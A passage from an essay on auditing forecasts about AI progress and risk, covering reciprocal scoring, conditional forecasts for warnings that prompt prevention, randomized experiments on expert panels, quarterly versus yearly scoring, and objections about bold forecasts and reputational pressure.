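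An audit should therefore use reciprocal scoring to motivate forecasters to work hard and to check whether the two sides of a dispute understand each other, not as evidence that a risk estimate is correct. The two groups of forecasters should also rely on different data and funders. When questions take years to resolve, auditors can combine reciprocal scoring with other signs of skill, such as the measures of forecasters' behavior and disposition that Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review.

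### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists expected smaller disasters to lead governments to protect people before a catastrophe could happen. A warning that prompts such protection may later look wrong because the catastrophe didn't happen. Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Gordon Moore, whose "law" forecast the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, said that it became more or less self-fulfilling because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it.

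A warning can lead people to prevent the event it predicts, so an auditor should ask forecasters for two probabilities at the start, one with preventive action and one without. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20 percent chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack if nobody adds safeguards and a 5 percent chance if companies do. If companies add them and no attack happens, only the 5 percent forecast should be scored. The auditor then checks whether attacks were more common in places that did not add safeguards. A forecaster who gave no second number in advance should not be able to claim afterward that the warning prevented the disaster.

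### Trying reforms on some panels

Researchers could test the effect of feedback on AI forecasters, a chance that the intelligence agencies missed, because AI forecasting panels already exist and record their answers. They could randomly split the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 339 experts into two halves. One half would see the trend baseline and the panel's past errors before each survey, and the other would continue as before. The same surprises would affect both halves, so the test would need relatively few events.

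The auditor should compare the two halves' medians as well as their members' individual scores, because a reform that only reduces noise would hardly change the median. Members of one half should not discuss their answers with the other. If the reform works, the second half can adopt it a year later, which gives the auditor another test.

This reform could easily backfire. Showing everybody the same trend line might make forecasts more accurate on average but also more alike, so that everyone misses a sudden change together. The auditor should therefore report the correlation between forecasters' errors in each half. Other reforms to test in the same way include reciprocal scoring and asking people to write down the best argument against their forecast.

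### How often to repeat it

RAND argues that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the world in the late 2020s. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI's time horizon grows tenfold in a year, so a yearly audit would mostly describe systems that are already out of date. But testing more often raises the risk of mistaking noise for a real effect. If a reform has no effect and each quarterly test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 19 percent.

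A reasonable compromise is to record forecasts continuously and score them every quarter, but publish conclusions about causes and reforms once a year. Certain events should trigger an early review. RAND's examples are an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and evidence that AI does more than half of AI research. Either would cast doubt on the assumptions behind forecasts of slow progress.

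### Objections

Most AI benchmarks follow one underlying trend, so there are too few independent events to answer some questions, such as whether a reform has reduced the field's typical error. But an auditor needs only one case to find an outdated starting figure or an ambiguous question, and experiments on panels partly avoid the shortage of independent events. Auditors should state each year which of their conclusions rest on a single trend.

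A more serious objection is that skill at short-range forecasts may not carry over to long-term risks. The 2022 tournament hasn't yet shown that it does, and its next questions resolve in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Until then, a good record on benchmarks can't be taken as proof that someone is right about extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reply in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that better forecasts would be very valuable even if the gains extended only one to five years ahead, because so many lives could be at stake. That is a good argument for auditing near-term forecasts, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate for 2100 more reliable.

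Audits might also discourage bold forecasts, since people who fear embarrassment will stay near the consensus. The Brier score itself favors a bold forecast when it is closer to the true chance. If everyone else gives an event a 5 percent chance and one person gives it 30 percent, that person has the better expected score whenever the true chance is above 17.5 percent. Concern for reputation is the bigger problem. Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest's survey and still reported in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Few people will be so open if newspapers publicize every miss, so the auditor should publish group results and let survey respondents stay anonymous.

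Company leaders who make public predictions should not get the same protection, because governments and investors act on what they say. Naming people also has a risk. *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI* warns that someone could build a good record and then use the trust it earned to push a bad prediction at the worst moment. This risk is greatest if people rely on a few top-ranked forecasters, so the tracker should show many forecasters' records and give each new prediction its own probability.
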